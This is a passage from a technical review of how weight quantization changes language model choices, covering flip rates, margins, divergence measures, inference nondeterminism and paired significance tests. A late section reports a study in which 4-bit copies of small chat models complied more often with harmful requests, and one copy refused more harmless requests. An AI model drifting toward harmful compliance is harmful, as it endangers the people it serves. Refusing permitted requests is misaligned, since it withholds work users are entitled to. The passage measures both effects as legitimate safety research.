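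Dutta and colleagues note that the true share of changed wrong answers that become right is usually above a third, because the remaining options are not equally likely. Their MMLU results had 43 wrong-to-wrong changes for every 100 flips. If the flips were split evenly between gains and losses, 50 of every 93 changed wrong answers became right, or roughly 54%. At that rate, the example would have 21 gains and 35 losses, a drop of 1.4 points. For a model that starts with 600 right answers, the same rates give 28 gains and 30 losses, so gains and losses are closer to equal on harder tests.

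Near-ties may also explain why the second choice is right so often. When a model gives two options almost the same probability, each is about equally likely to be correct, if the model's probabilities are at all reliable. When quantization reverses many such pairs, the model therefore gains about as many right answers as it loses.

Several recent studies support the explanation based on margins. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) compares outputs at different precisions on 100 GSM8K problems per model. In one model, the size of the margin determined whether the output changed. The average margin was 0.015 where the outputs diverged and 3.93 where they agreed, while rounding caused statistically equivalent shifts in the two groups.

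*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) turns this into a formula for reward models, which score candidate answers so that a training program can prefer the better one. If rounding adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average of zero, a comparison with margin $m$ reverses with probability

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% at an exact tie, 16% when the margin equals $\sigma$ and 2% when it is twice as large. Across 30 combinations of model and quantization method, 89 to 100% of the reversals had margins below $2\sigma$.

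The same rounding can therefore change few choices on one set of items and many on another. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) tests a model with 421 million weights that chooses from a list of options in a single pass, without generating text. Rounding its weights to 4 bits changed 4.3% of its choices on items resembling its training data and 21.4% on 800 questions from public benchmarks. The margin was below 1 on 4% of the first set and 59% of the second. Of the 171 choices that changed on the public benchmarks, 52 went from right to wrong, 48 from wrong to right and 71 from one wrong option to another.

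Gains no longer offset losses when quantization damages a model severely. Dutta and colleagues' 8-bit SmoothQuant copy of Yi 34B changed 36.4% of the right answers on MMLU and 55.2% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the model in the example would lose 255 right answers and could gain at most 166. Gains are also limited when a model already scores near the maximum, since one with 990 right answers out of 1,000 can gain only 10 more.

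### From shifted probabilities to changed choices

Two measures describe how far quantization moves a model's probabilities. If $p_i$ is the reference model's probability for option or token $i$ and $q_i$ is the copy's, total variation (TV) and KL divergence are

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i| , \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i} .$$

Total variation is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose the reference gives two options probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. If the copy gives them 0.55 and 0.45, total variation is 0.05 and KL divergence is 0.0051. If the copy gives 0.50 to each, total variation doubles to 0.10, but KL divergence almost quadruples, to 0.0201.

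The derivation follows from what happens to small changes. Let quantization add $\varepsilon u_i$ to the score of option $i$, where the numbers $u_i$ set the pattern of the change and $\varepsilon$ sets its size. Softmax then gives

$$q_i = \frac{p_i e^{\varepsilon u_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{\varepsilon u_j}} \approx p_i + \varepsilon\, p_i (u_i - \bar u), \qquad \bar u = \sum_j p_j u_j .$$

Every probability moves in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and so does total variation:

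$$\mathrm{TV} \approx \frac{\varepsilon}{2} \sum_i p_i |u_i - \bar u| .$$

Putting the same $q_i$ into the definition of KL divergence gives

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln \sum_j p_j e^{\varepsilon u_j} - \varepsilon \bar u \approx \frac{\varepsilon^2}{2} \sum_i p_i (u_i - \bar u)^2 .$$

KL divergence is zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, so it has a minimum where they match. The terms in $\varepsilon$ therefore cancel and leave a term in $\varepsilon^2$, so the divergence rises slowly at first.

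The number of changed choices depends on how many items have small margins. Let $\rho$ be the density of margins near zero, meaning the share of items per unit of margin. A shift of size $d$ toward the second choice reverses every item whose margin is below $d$, which is a share of about $\rho d$. If half the shifts go in that direction, then

$$\text{share of changed choices} \approx \frac{1}{2}\, \rho \times (\text{average size of the shift in margin}).$$

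The margin shifts by $\varepsilon (u_1 - u_2)$, so the share of choices that change is proportional to the size of the disturbance, $\varepsilon$. Total variation is also proportional to $\varepsilon$, and KL divergence is proportional to $\varepsilon^2$, so the share of changed choices grows in proportion to total variation and to the square root of KL divergence. Flips scale the same way if a constant fraction of the changed choices switch between right and wrong.

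Felicio (2026) tested these relations in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, using 802 altered copies of 19 open models. The copies came from nine kinds of alteration, including several quantization methods, the removal of weights or layers, and random noise. Felicio ran each copy and its original on the same text and compared their next-token probabilities at every position. She counts a flip whenever the most probable token changes, whether or not either token is right, so her measure is churn counted over tokens.

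The share of the model's first-choice tokens that changed was roughly equal to the total variation, so a total variation of 0.04 means that roughly 4% of those tokens changed. The ratio of that share to the total variation had a median of 1.05 and was between 0.89 and 1.29 for 95% of the copies.

A simple case suggests why the ratio is near one. Suppose only two tokens compete, so that a margin $g$ gives the first a probability of $\sigma(g) = 1/(1+e^{-g})$. A small shift $\Delta g$ moves a share $\sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,|\Delta g|$ of the probability. If margins have the same density $\rho$ everywhere and shifts are the same size on average at every margin, the average total variation is

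$$\rho \times (\text{average } |\Delta g|) \times \int_0^\infty \sigma(g)\,\sigma(-g)\,dg .$$

The integral is exactly one half, so this formula is the same as the one for changed choices. Unlike in the simple case, large margins in real models are rarer than small ones, which raises the ratio, and probability also moves among other tokens, which lowers it. Felicio found that these two effects largely offset each other.

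Only a much weaker limit is certain. If the first choice changes at some position, total variation there must be at least half the gap between the reference model's top two probabilities. This limit held at all 2.76 million changed positions that Felicio checked, but the typical copy had only 16% as many changes as the limit allows.

KL divergence is harder to convert into changed choices because the conversion needs the square root at each token, and reports give the average divergence over tokens. An average of 0.0025 could come from 0.0025 at every token, which gives an average square root of 0.05. It could also come from 0.25 at one token in a hundred and zero at the rest, which gives an average square root of 0.005. The second case is closer to GSM8K, where the model is nearly certain of most tokens and a few account for most of the divergence.

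The conversion factor varied about fourfold across models and texts in Felicio's data. When she compared copies of different models on different texts, the copy with the lower KL divergence had more changed tokens in 11% of pairs. Ranking by total variation gave the wrong order in 1%. For copies of the same model on the same text, ranking by KL divergence gave the wrong order in 0.2% of pairs, so it is a sound way to rank copies within a single report.

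The square root also makes an improvement look smaller when measured by changed tokens than by KL divergence. Felicio compared Gemma 3 checkpoints that had quantization-aware training with ordinary quantized copies. The training reduced KL divergence to 29–57% of the level in the ordinary copies, but reduced the share of changed tokens only to 55–77%.

These relations do not always hold. At 2 bits, nearly every token can change, and the square-root rule fails. The ratio of churn to total variation fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo on code. Felicio could not test FP8 because most of those runs produced invalid numbers. *Sirius-Tiamat* found ratios of 0.92 on familiar items and 1.83 on the public benchmarks, where the expected ratio was below 0.6. It suggests that the same shift in probability changes more choices when many items are close to a tie. For classification with uncertain labels, total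 variation can therefore underestimate churn by almost half.

### Do margins shrink?

The derivation assumes that rounding pushes margins up as often as down. Felicio checked this at positions with a margin below 1 in 372 copies. The median share of downward shifts was 50.4%, and the share was between 48.8% and 52.3% in nine-tenths of the copies.

Another study appears to contradict this. According to *Sirius-Tiamat*, Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama (2026), in *Which Decisions Low-Bit Quantization Breaks, and How to Predict Them*, propose that quantization shrinks margins in a roughly linear way:

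$$m' \approx c\,m + b ,$$

where $m$ is the margin before quantization, $m'$ is the margin after it and $c$ is usually below one. They are reported to predict the flip rates of 16 language models from this fit.

The two findings can both be true, because proportional shrinking hardly affects small margins. Suppose $c$ is 0.9, $b$ is zero and rounding adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. An item with a margin of 5 loses 0.5 on average, and about 69% of the shifts at that margin are downward. An item with a margin of 0.5 loses 0.05 on average, and 52% of its shifts are downward, which is within Felicio's range. Shrinking alone would not change any answers, because a positive margin multiplied by 0.9 is still positive. The noise changes the answers, and shrinking makes some margins small enough for the noise to reverse.

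A clearly negative $b$ would be a real conflict, since it lowers small and large margins alike. *Sirius-Tiamat* gives no values for $b$ in its summary of the other study, but it found a negative $b$ in its own model. Its slopes for rounding were between 0.95 and 1.01, so margins hardly shrank, but the offset $b$ went from -0.02 at 8 bits to -0.43 at 4 bits and -1.23 at 3 bits. With the offset and noise it measured at 4 bits, about 63% of small margins would fall.

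Part of that difference may come from how the two studies define a margin. Felicio follows the same two tokens before and after quantization. *Sirius-Tiamat* compares the original first choice with whichever rival scores highest after rounding. When there are several rivals, random noise is likely to raise at least one of them, so this margin tends to fall even if the noise is unbiased. The studies also used different kinds of models, text generators in one and a small classifier in the other.

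Other evidence on near-ties mostly favors Felicio. *Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) examines models that fill in many tokens at once, with weights and activations quantized to 4 bits. Among token choices with a margin below 0.1, 47% changed in one model and 51% in the other. A strong downward push would have changed well over half.

Quantization does shrink margins on questions that were not near ties, at least in some builds. *HiFA4* (2026), a paper on 4-bit attention, found noticeably smaller margins after direct 4-bit rounding, even on questions that the original and both quantized versions answered correctly. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit GPTQ lowers a model's confidence in the true label, mostly where confidence was already low.

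But when a model has chosen a wrong answer, losing confidence in the true one can widen the margin of its choice. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) found that small models at 4 bits stayed about as confident in their chosen answers while their accuracy fell. For the model with 0.6 billion weights, the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) rose from 0.18 at 16 bits to 0.33 at 4 bits. Quantization therefore doesn't shrink margins in every model, and a tester can't assume that a damaged copy will be less confident.

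### What perplexity and accuracy miss

Perplexity, the other common check on a quantized model, can hide changes in the same way as accuracy. It depends on the average logarithm of the probabilities that a model gives to the actual next tokens. Suppose the reference gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the quantized copy gives them 0.8 and 0.3125. Both pairs multiply to 0.25, so the perplexity is 2 for both models, although both probabilities changed substantially. Dutta and colleagues found that quantization changes the logarithms much as symmetric noise would, with increases at some tokens offsetting decreases at others.

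Rababah and colleagues compared four models of 3 to 8 billion weights with copies quantized in llama.cpp to between 8 and 2 bits. They found that the copies usually answered a different set of questions correctly than the originals did, even when accuracy and perplexity held steady.

Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues measured the distributions directly in *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026). They ran five small models on four benchmarks, in BF16 and at five lower precisions. For Teuken-7B on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, a simple 4-bit format lowered accuracy only from 68.9% to 68.7%. But 4.84% of the answers flipped, and the total variation was 0.56, so more than half the probability had moved.

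That result is consistent with Felicio's ratio of about one. Total variation covers every token that could come next after the prompt, while flips depend on the relative probabilities of a few complete answers. Probability can move between tokens that begin none of those answers without affecting the score. Qamar and colleagues also prove that grouping tokens into answers can never increase total variation and may reduce it greatly. Total variation over the whole vocabulary therefore can't be used to predict changed labels, and testers who care about labels need to compute it over the labels.

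Measuring how much probability quantization moves can still distinguish builds that accuracy does not. Across the models tested, the mixed 4-bit format Q4_K generally moved less probability than the simpler Q4_0, at a similar file size.

### Do flips matter if accuracy holds?

Dutta and colleagues partly accept the objection that it doesn't matter which questions a copy gets right, as long as it gets as many right as the original. They write that accuracy may be sufficient when the intended task closely resembles the benchmark, and that flips are only a warning, which may or may not correspond to visible harm. In the 1,000-question example, someone who needs a model to answer exam questions and doesn't care how the old model answered them loses almost nothing.

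The objection fails when the particular answers matter. If a research team labels half of a document collection with the reference model and the rest with the quantized copy, the two halves will be labeled inconsistently, even if they are equally accurate. Felicio also cites stored outputs and regression tests, since both depend on getting the same answer as before. The losses may also fall mainly on one class, as with the threat messages in the earlier example.

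Accuracy on one task is also a poor guide to performance on tasks with smaller margins. Rodolà found that even when quantized models kept their classification accuracy, they changed 14 to 46% of their top results in document retrieval. Training a classifier pushes the score of the correct class away from the others, but nothing comparable separates the best document from the second best. A classification test is therefore the wrong evidence for approving such a model for search.

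A flat score can also hide an increase in one kind of error. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) studies agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling software tools. When quantization reverses a small margin, the model switches to its next most likely option, which is often a mistake the original model already made occasionally. Only 0.18% of the failures were new. Gemma 4, which already tended to invent plausible tool names, did so more after quantization. Testing the full-precision model can therefore show which errors are likely to become more common.

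The evidence that flips predict worse writing is weaker. Dutta and colleagues tested this with MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, using GPT-4 as the judge. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 at 16 bits, and its six quantized copies scored between 6.80 and 7.23. For the larger models, copies with more flips on MMLU tended to lose more points on MT-Bench.

However, three of the six copies of Llama 2 13B scored higher than the original. Dutta and colleagues attribute such rises to noise in GPT-4's judgments, but the same noise could explain part of the declines. The 8-bit GPTQ copy of the 70B model also scored 0.2 points lower, although that scheme had caused hardly any flips. Dutta and colleagues also read the 70B model's responses in detail and describe real faults, such as ignored instructions, but they chose their ten examples from about 30 questions with similar problems.

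Even a precise count of changed choices doesn't show whether the changes raised or lowered accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of removing weights from Gemma 3 4B at the same KL divergence on GSM8K, where both changed nearly the same share of tokens. One lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, and the other raised it by 4.8. A tester who has the correct answers can distinguish such cases by reporting how many answers became wrong and how many became right.

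## Telling an effect of quantization from ordinary variation

A language model can give different answers to the same question even when its weights and nominal precision stay the same. Some of the flips between a reference model and its quantized copy may therefore have causes other than quantization. If 2% of the answers flip when a tester runs the reference model again, a 2% flip rate for the copy is no evidence of an effect.

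### What changes answers at the same precision

On small tests, sampling can change a score by many points. At a temperature above zero, the software draws each token at random, so a new random seed produces a new text. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine small reasoning models with 20 seeds each. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with the most variation on two mathematics tests of only 30 and 40 questions. A model with a 50% chance of solving each of 30 questions would have a standard deviation of 9 points from chance alone. Averaging ten runs would reduce that to about 3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on tests this small.

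At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, but answers can still vary. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

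The order of additions often depends on how many requests a server handles at once, because the server processes requests together in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the graphics processor splits up long sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave identical results, so the processor itself is not random. But multiplying one row alone gave a different result from multiplying it as part of a larger batch. Users of a hosted model can't control how many other people are sending requests, so their answers can vary with the server's load.

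The order of additions also depends on the engine (the program that runs the model), the number and type of graphics processors, and the kernels (the low-level routines that do the calculations). In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects with Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 questions. Each row of the table compares one change with the same 16-bit baseline.

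| Change from the baseline | Flips | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same command run again | 1.3% | +0.02 |
| Different engine | 2.8% | +0.08 |
| One graphics processor instead of eight | 2.4% | +0.01 |
| Older type of graphics processor | 2.7% | +0.14 |
| FP8 weights and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 |
| FP8 cache and attention | 9.0% | -0.79 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | -1.73 |

All three quantized versions had more flips than the unquantized reruns. The two FP8 versions had almost the same flip rate, but only one of them lost accuracy.

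Larger differences between set-ups can come from software faults. A 4-bit copy of Llama 3.3 70B scored 17.7% in the vLLM engine, compared with 57.2% for the original. The same file's score fell much less in another engine, so Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in vLLM. Rerunning the test in vLLM would not have revealed this.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also ran the same models on five computer clusters. One model's score on the 30-question test, averaged over several seeds, varied by up to 8 points between clusters. If each average covered ten runs, the highest and lowest of the five could still differ by 4 or 5 points by chance alone, so hardware may account for only part of the difference.

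### How a small difference changes a whole text

Rounding differences usually leave the chosen token unchanged, but they can reverse a near-tie. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model run at 16 bits and a temperature of zero. On one set-up, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. On another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next, so from that point the two runs were continuing different texts. Their later probabilities could differ by far more than a rounding error.

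Long answers contain more chances for this to happen. If each token has a probability $h$ of changing, a text of $n$ tokens stays identical with probability

$$P(\text{same text}) = (1-h)^n .$$

With $h = 0.001$, about 90% of 100-token answers would stay the same, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers and almost no 10,000-token answers would.

Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size, always at a temperature of zero. For a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion weights, the standard deviation of accuracy was 9.2 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions, and 1.0 point on a 500-question test. For a Qwen model of similar size that doesn't write out long reasoning, it was 1.7 points on AIME. Calculating in 32 bits removed the variation on AIME and reduced it to 0.1 points on the larger test for the DeepSeek model.

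Some engines offer kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% from using them in one engine. Even with these kernels, results can differ between types of graphics processor, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026).

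### Caching and 4-bit agents

Servers also save time by reusing the key-value cache. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, the server can read the stored attention data for that text instead of recomputing it. Agents benefit most because they resend a growing transcript at every step.

Patodiya's *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) tests the effect on 80 agent tasks, with one request at a time and a temperature of zero. Without reuse, repeated runs matched in every token. With reuse, Qwen2.5-7B often produced a different transcript from the uncached run, and the difference grew at lower precision:

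| Weights | Tasks with a different transcript |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 37.4% |
| 8-bit | 59.5% |
| 4-bit | 82.5% |
| 3-bit | 77.1% |

These are averages over ten random task orders in llama.cpp. Task order had little effect on the averages, although some individual tasks diverged only in certain orders.

Near-ties were about as common at 4 bits as at 16, but reusing the cache reversed more of them at 4 bits because it typically shifted the margin by 0.16, compared with 0.028 at 16 bits. To find the cause, Patodiya converted the 4-bit weights back into a 16-bit file, which kept their rounded values but made llama.cpp use its 16-bit kernels. The share of changed transcripts fell to 33.4%. Most of the extra variation therefore came from how llama.cpp calculates with 4-bit weights, rather than from the rounded weights themselves.

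Measuring ordinary variation only on the reference model is risky. With caching on, a 4-bit copy in llama.cpp differs more from its own uncached run than the 16-bit model differs from its own. A tester who uses the 16-bit figure as the baseline for both will mistake some of the 4-bit copy's variation for a difference between the two models' choices.

Agent tasks are also more likely to vary than answers to single questions. On GSM8K, a school mathematics test, caching changed only 3.5% of the 16-bit model's output texts. An agent task takes about ten requests, and if each had a 3.5% chance of changing, about 30% of tasks would change. That is close to the 37.4% Patodiya measured, though the two workloads differ.

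A model's answer often stays the same when its text changes. On GSM8K, caching changed 42 to 48% of the quantized models' texts, but across these and the 16-bit runs, only 20 of 1,300 answers switched between right and wrong. The cached run was right in 13 of those cases and the uncached run in seven, a split that chance could easily produce. The original scoring program had counted about four times as many switches because it marked correct answers in unexpected formats as wrong. Testers should therefore check the program that extracts the answers before they count switches.

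### Comparing quantization with a baseline of flips

Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, measured how quantization and ordinary changes affected models' choices on the same 2,400 questions. They used two Cloudflare models, with 9 and 27 billion weights, that choose one option from a fixed list. The table gives the number of choices that changed, whether or not either choice was right.

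| What changed | 9B model | 27B model |
|---|---|---|
| Restart of llama.cpp, 16-bit | 0 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, 16-bit | 0 | 4 |
| Restart of vLLM, FP8 | 5 | 0 |
| Restart of vLLM, NVFP4 | 20 | 22 |
| Engine, 16-bit | 6 to 8 | 13 to 16 |
| Batch size from 1 to 8, 16-bit | 8 | 15 |
| Kernel, 16-bit | 10 | 14 |
| 16-bit to 8-bit in llama.cpp (Q8_0) | 21 | 25 |
| 16-bit to FP8 in vLLM | 51 | 39 |
| 16-bit to 4-bit in llama.cpp (Q4_K_M) | 139 | 84 |
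| 16-bit to NVFP4 in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

A tester can easily introduce a difference by accident, as the kernel change shows. The software chose a kernel based on which add-on packages were installed, and the version used in the study did not report which kernel it had used.

Blagojevich and Sunderland subtract the baseline from the number of choices that quantization changed. For the 9B model, FP8 changed 51 choices and restarting the FP8 server changed 5, which leaves 46, or 1.9% of the questions. NVFP4 changed 139 choices against a baseline of 20, which leaves 119, or 5.0%. FP8 changed more choices than a restart did for both models, contrary to their prediction.

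Subtraction probably removes too much. Independent disturbances partly cancel, so their sizes combine as

$$\sigma_{\text{total}} = \sqrt{\sigma_{\text{quantization}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{other}}^2} .$$

If the number of changed choices is proportional to the size of the disturbance, as in the previous section, NVFP4 accounts for about $\sqrt{139^2 - 20^2}$, or 138, of the 139 changes. Simple subtraction would give 119, which fits the data less well. Blagojevich and Sunderland started the 27B NVFP4 server three times, and its choices differed from the reference model's on 137, 139 and 137 questions. The first server's choices differed from those of each of the other two on 22 questions, so a restart changes which near-ties reverse but hardly changes how many do.

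The baseline comes from one build on one set-up. Restarting the NVFP4 server changed either 4 or 22 choices, depending on which two of the three servers were compared, and most other builds had only one restart. The study also used a single type of graphics processor. By contrast, *Sirius-Tiamat* found no changes in 2,294 decisions when a small classifier ran at 32 bits with different batch sizes and question orders. Blagojevich and Sunderland cite another study in which benchmark scores varied by up to 16.6 points across five engines. They therefore recommend running both precisions in the same engine, restarting the quantized build more than once and recording which kernel ran.

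### Testing whether accuracy changed

In the 1,000-question example from the previous section, the quantized copy lost 40 right answers and gained 38. McNemar's test uses only these 78 flips, because questions that both versions got right or both got wrong don't favor either version. If the versions are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a gain as a loss. A 39-39 split, the only one more even than 40-38, would then occur about 9% of the time. The p-value, which is the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one, is therefore 0.91, so the test gives no evidence that the versions differ in accuracy.

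With enough flips, a tester can use McNemar's original approximation instead:

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(L-G)^2}{L+G} = \frac{(40-38)^2}{78} \approx 0.05 ,$$

where $L$ and $G$ are the losses and gains, as before. The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. Kübler and colleagues use an exact, one-sided version that looks only for losses, which makes real losses easier to detect.

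A p-value doesn't indicate how large a loss might be, so the tester also needs a standard error. Each question contributes -1 for a loss, +1 for a gain or 0 for no change. The variance of these values is their mean square minus the square of their mean, so for $N$ questions

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\left[\frac{G+L}{N} - \left(\frac{G-L}{N}\right)^2\right]} .$$

In the example this gives 0.88 points. If the tester treats the runs as independent, as though each version had answered different questions, the formula uses only the two accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$:

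$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{independent}} = \sqrt{\frac{a_1(1-a_1) + a_2(1-a_2)}{N}} .$$

For independent runs with accuracies of 70.0% and 69.8%, the error is 2.05 points. The paired error is smaller because both runs use the same questions, so differences in question difficulty largely cancel. A tester using independent runs would need more than five times as many questions to get an equally small error.

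In tests by Kübler and colleagues, the FP8 cache lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by only 0.79 points, but the paired test was sensitive enough to detect the drop (p = 0.00002). The other FP8 version had nearly as many flips, but about as many answers changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong, and the test detected no loss.

Questions that never flip take computing time but don't help to detect a change. Kübler and colleagues ran the original 8B model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This cut MMLU-Pro from 12,032 questions to 6,807 but kept 2,116 of the 2,472 flips caused by a 4-bit copy. Accuracy on a test shortened this way can't be compared with published scores.

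For models that sample their answers, the tester can score several answers to each question from both the original and quantized versions, average each version's scores for that question, and compare the averages question by question. Treating 20 answers to one question as 20 separate questions would make the result look much more certain than it is.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean "equivalent"

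A test can fail to find a difference because there is none, or because it has too few questions. Suppose a quantized copy loses 8 of the original model's right answers on a 100-question test and gains 3 new ones. Accuracy falls by 5 points, but the p-value is 0.23, so the difference is not significant. The 90% confidence interval runs from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 0.4, so this result does not show that quantization was harmless.

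To show equivalence, the tester first chooses an equivalence margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter. The tester then checks whether the data rule out both a loss and a gain larger than the margin. With two one-sided tests at the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% interval lies inside the margin. For the 1,000-question example, the interval is

$$-0.2 \pm 1.645 \times 0.88 ,$$

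or -1.65 to +1.25 points. That is within a margin of 2 points, so the two accuracies are equivalent by that standard. If the tester had treated the runs as independent, the interval would have been -3.6 to +3.2, and the same answers would not have shown equivalence.

The conclusion depends on the margin, which is why the tester has to choose it before seeing the results. The example doesn't show equivalence within 1 point. At the same flip rate $f$, even a perfectly even split of gains and losses would need

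$$N > \frac{1.645^2 f}{\delta^2} = \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.078}{0.01^2} \approx 2{,}100$$

questions for a margin $\delta$ of 1 point. A tester who wants a good chance of success needs several times as many, because gains and losses rarely split exactly evenly.

A difference between two versions can also be statistically significant yet small enough for them to count as equivalent. An FP8 cache lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy by 0.29 points over 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025. The 90% interval for the loss is about 0.06 to 0.52 points. The loss is probably real, but the whole interval is below 1 point, so someone who had chosen 1 point as the margin for equivalence could accept it.

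In Patodiya's test of the converted 4-bit model, by contrast, the share of changed transcripts was 4.1 points lower than for the 16-bit model, with a 95% interval from 17.8 points lower to 9.7 points higher. Because the interval includes zero, the test did not detect a difference, but the interval is too wide to show that the two models were equivalent.

A paired test can't identify the cause of a difference. If the quantized model ran with a different engine or prompt template from the full-precision model, a larger sample would measure the combined effect more precisely but wouldn't isolate the effect of quantization.

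### An experiment on refusals

Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, applied paired tests to three small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. One test used 562 harmful requests, and the other used 400 different ones. A larger language model judged whether each reply complied. The chat models generated all replies at a temperature of zero. Repeating 100 requests with the same 16-bit weights gave identical text for both models checked, so the software added no variation.

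Kaya used 8-bit copies as a baseline. Quantizing to 8 bits hardly changed the probability assigned to ordinary text, yet between 65% and 93% of the copies' replies on the 562-request test differed from the original's. The judge's labels changed much less often, and the changes nearly canceled out.

| 562-request test | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels changed at 8 bits | 9.6% | 10.1% | 3.0% |
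| Change in compliance at 8 bits (points) | +0.7 | -1.2 | -1.2 |
| Labels changed at 4 bits | 18.0% | 18.5% | 8.0% |
| Change in compliance at 4 bits (points) | +6.2 | 0.0 | -1.6 |

The 8-bit baseline is stricter than a simple rerun because an 8-bit copy has slightly different weights. It shows how many labels can change when the weights change too little to move the overall compliance rate noticeably. At 4 bits, the number of changed labels alone would have been misleading. For the Llama copy, 104 labels changed, split evenly between more and less compliance. For the Qwen2.5 copy, 101 changed, but 68 moved toward compliance and 33 away from it, raising the compliance rate from 18.0% to 24.2% (p = 0.002 after correction for multiple tests).

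On the 400-request test, the 4-bit Llama copy's compliance rate fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, a drop of 10.3 points with a 95% interval of 6.2 to 14.0. Sixty-seven labels changed, 54 of them toward refusal. The 8-bit copy's rate fell by only 1.3 points, which could be due to chance. Neither Qwen model changed significantly on this test.

The Llama copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in a similar style, so better recognition of harm does not fully explain its increased refusals. This result was exploratory and was not corrected for multiple tests.

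Kaya had set an equivalence margin of 5 points. By the judge's labels, Llama and Qwen3 met it on the 562-request test. Kaya also labeled a sample of the replies by hand, without knowing which model had written them. These labels confirmed the increase for Qwen2.5 but put it at 19.4 points, with a 95% interval of 6.0 to 33.4, so the direction of the change is much more certain than its size. For the other two models, the intervals from the hand labels were too wide to establish equivalence.

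#### Random, mirrored and scaled errors

Any disturbance of the weights might make a particular model more or less willing to comply. To test this, Kaya calculated the rounding error $E$ in each weight matrix $W$ and built 16-bit models of the form

$$W' = W + aE .$$

Setting $a = 1$ reproduces the 4-bit weights, $a = -1$ reverses the sign of the error, and $a = \tfrac{1}{2}$ and $a = 2$ halve and double the error. Six more copies had random errors of the same size as the 4-bit error. Three had the real errors shuffled within their groups of 64 weights, and three had random noise instead. The table shows the change in compliance for the two models that had shifted, each on the test where it shifted.

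| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B (points) | Llama 3.2 3B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual 4-bit copy | +6.2 | -10.3 |
| Mirrored | -3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half size | +2.7 | -5.8 |
| Double size | +10.7 | -17.8 |
| Random, average of six | +0.4 | -1.1 |
| Random, lowest to highest | -2.5 to +2.7 | -7.3 to +6.5 |

The mirrored error moved the estimate in the opposite direction, and the shifts from the random errors averaged close to zero. If any disturbance of this size made Llama refuse more, the mirrored error and most of the random ones should have done so too. The shift also grew steadily with the size of the real error. Kaya concludes that each shift depends on the specific pattern of the rounding error.

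The mirrored copies also let us split the effect roughly into two parts. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results is the part that reverses with the sign of the error, and half their sum is the part that does not. For Llama, these parts are -7.0 and -3.3 points, so up to a third of the drop could be a general response to damage. Neither mirrored result was significantly different from zero, but both clearly differed from the real one.

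The random copies are weaker evidence that rounding errors are unusual. Compliance across Llama's six random copies has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the shift from actual rounding is less than two standard deviations from their average. Two of the three shuffled copies lowered compliance by 6 points or more, and one noise copy raised it by 6.5. Many errors of this size may therefore have a real effect on compliance, up or down. Six copies are too few to determine how often that happens.

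Other 4-bit methods gave different results. AWQ raised Qwen2.5's compliance by 4.8 points but did not noticeably change Llama's. The Q4_K_M format of llama.cpp changed 12 to 16% of the labels without significantly changing either model's overall compliance rate. MXFP4 reduced the probability of ordinary text more than the default 4-bit format did, but left Qwen2.5's rate on the 562-request test almost unchanged. Perplexity would not have reliably predicted changes in compliance. The half-size error raised Llama's perplexity by only 0.5%, but the model already complied 5.8 points less often.

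## Whether all labels in a classification task are affected equally

Quantization can leave a classifier's accuracy unchanged while making it much worse at recognizing one label. Suppose a test set has 1,000 online comments, of which 950 are benign and 50 hateful. The reference model labels 912 benign and 40 hateful comments correctly. A quantized copy labels 922 benign and 30 hateful comments correctly, for the same total of 952.

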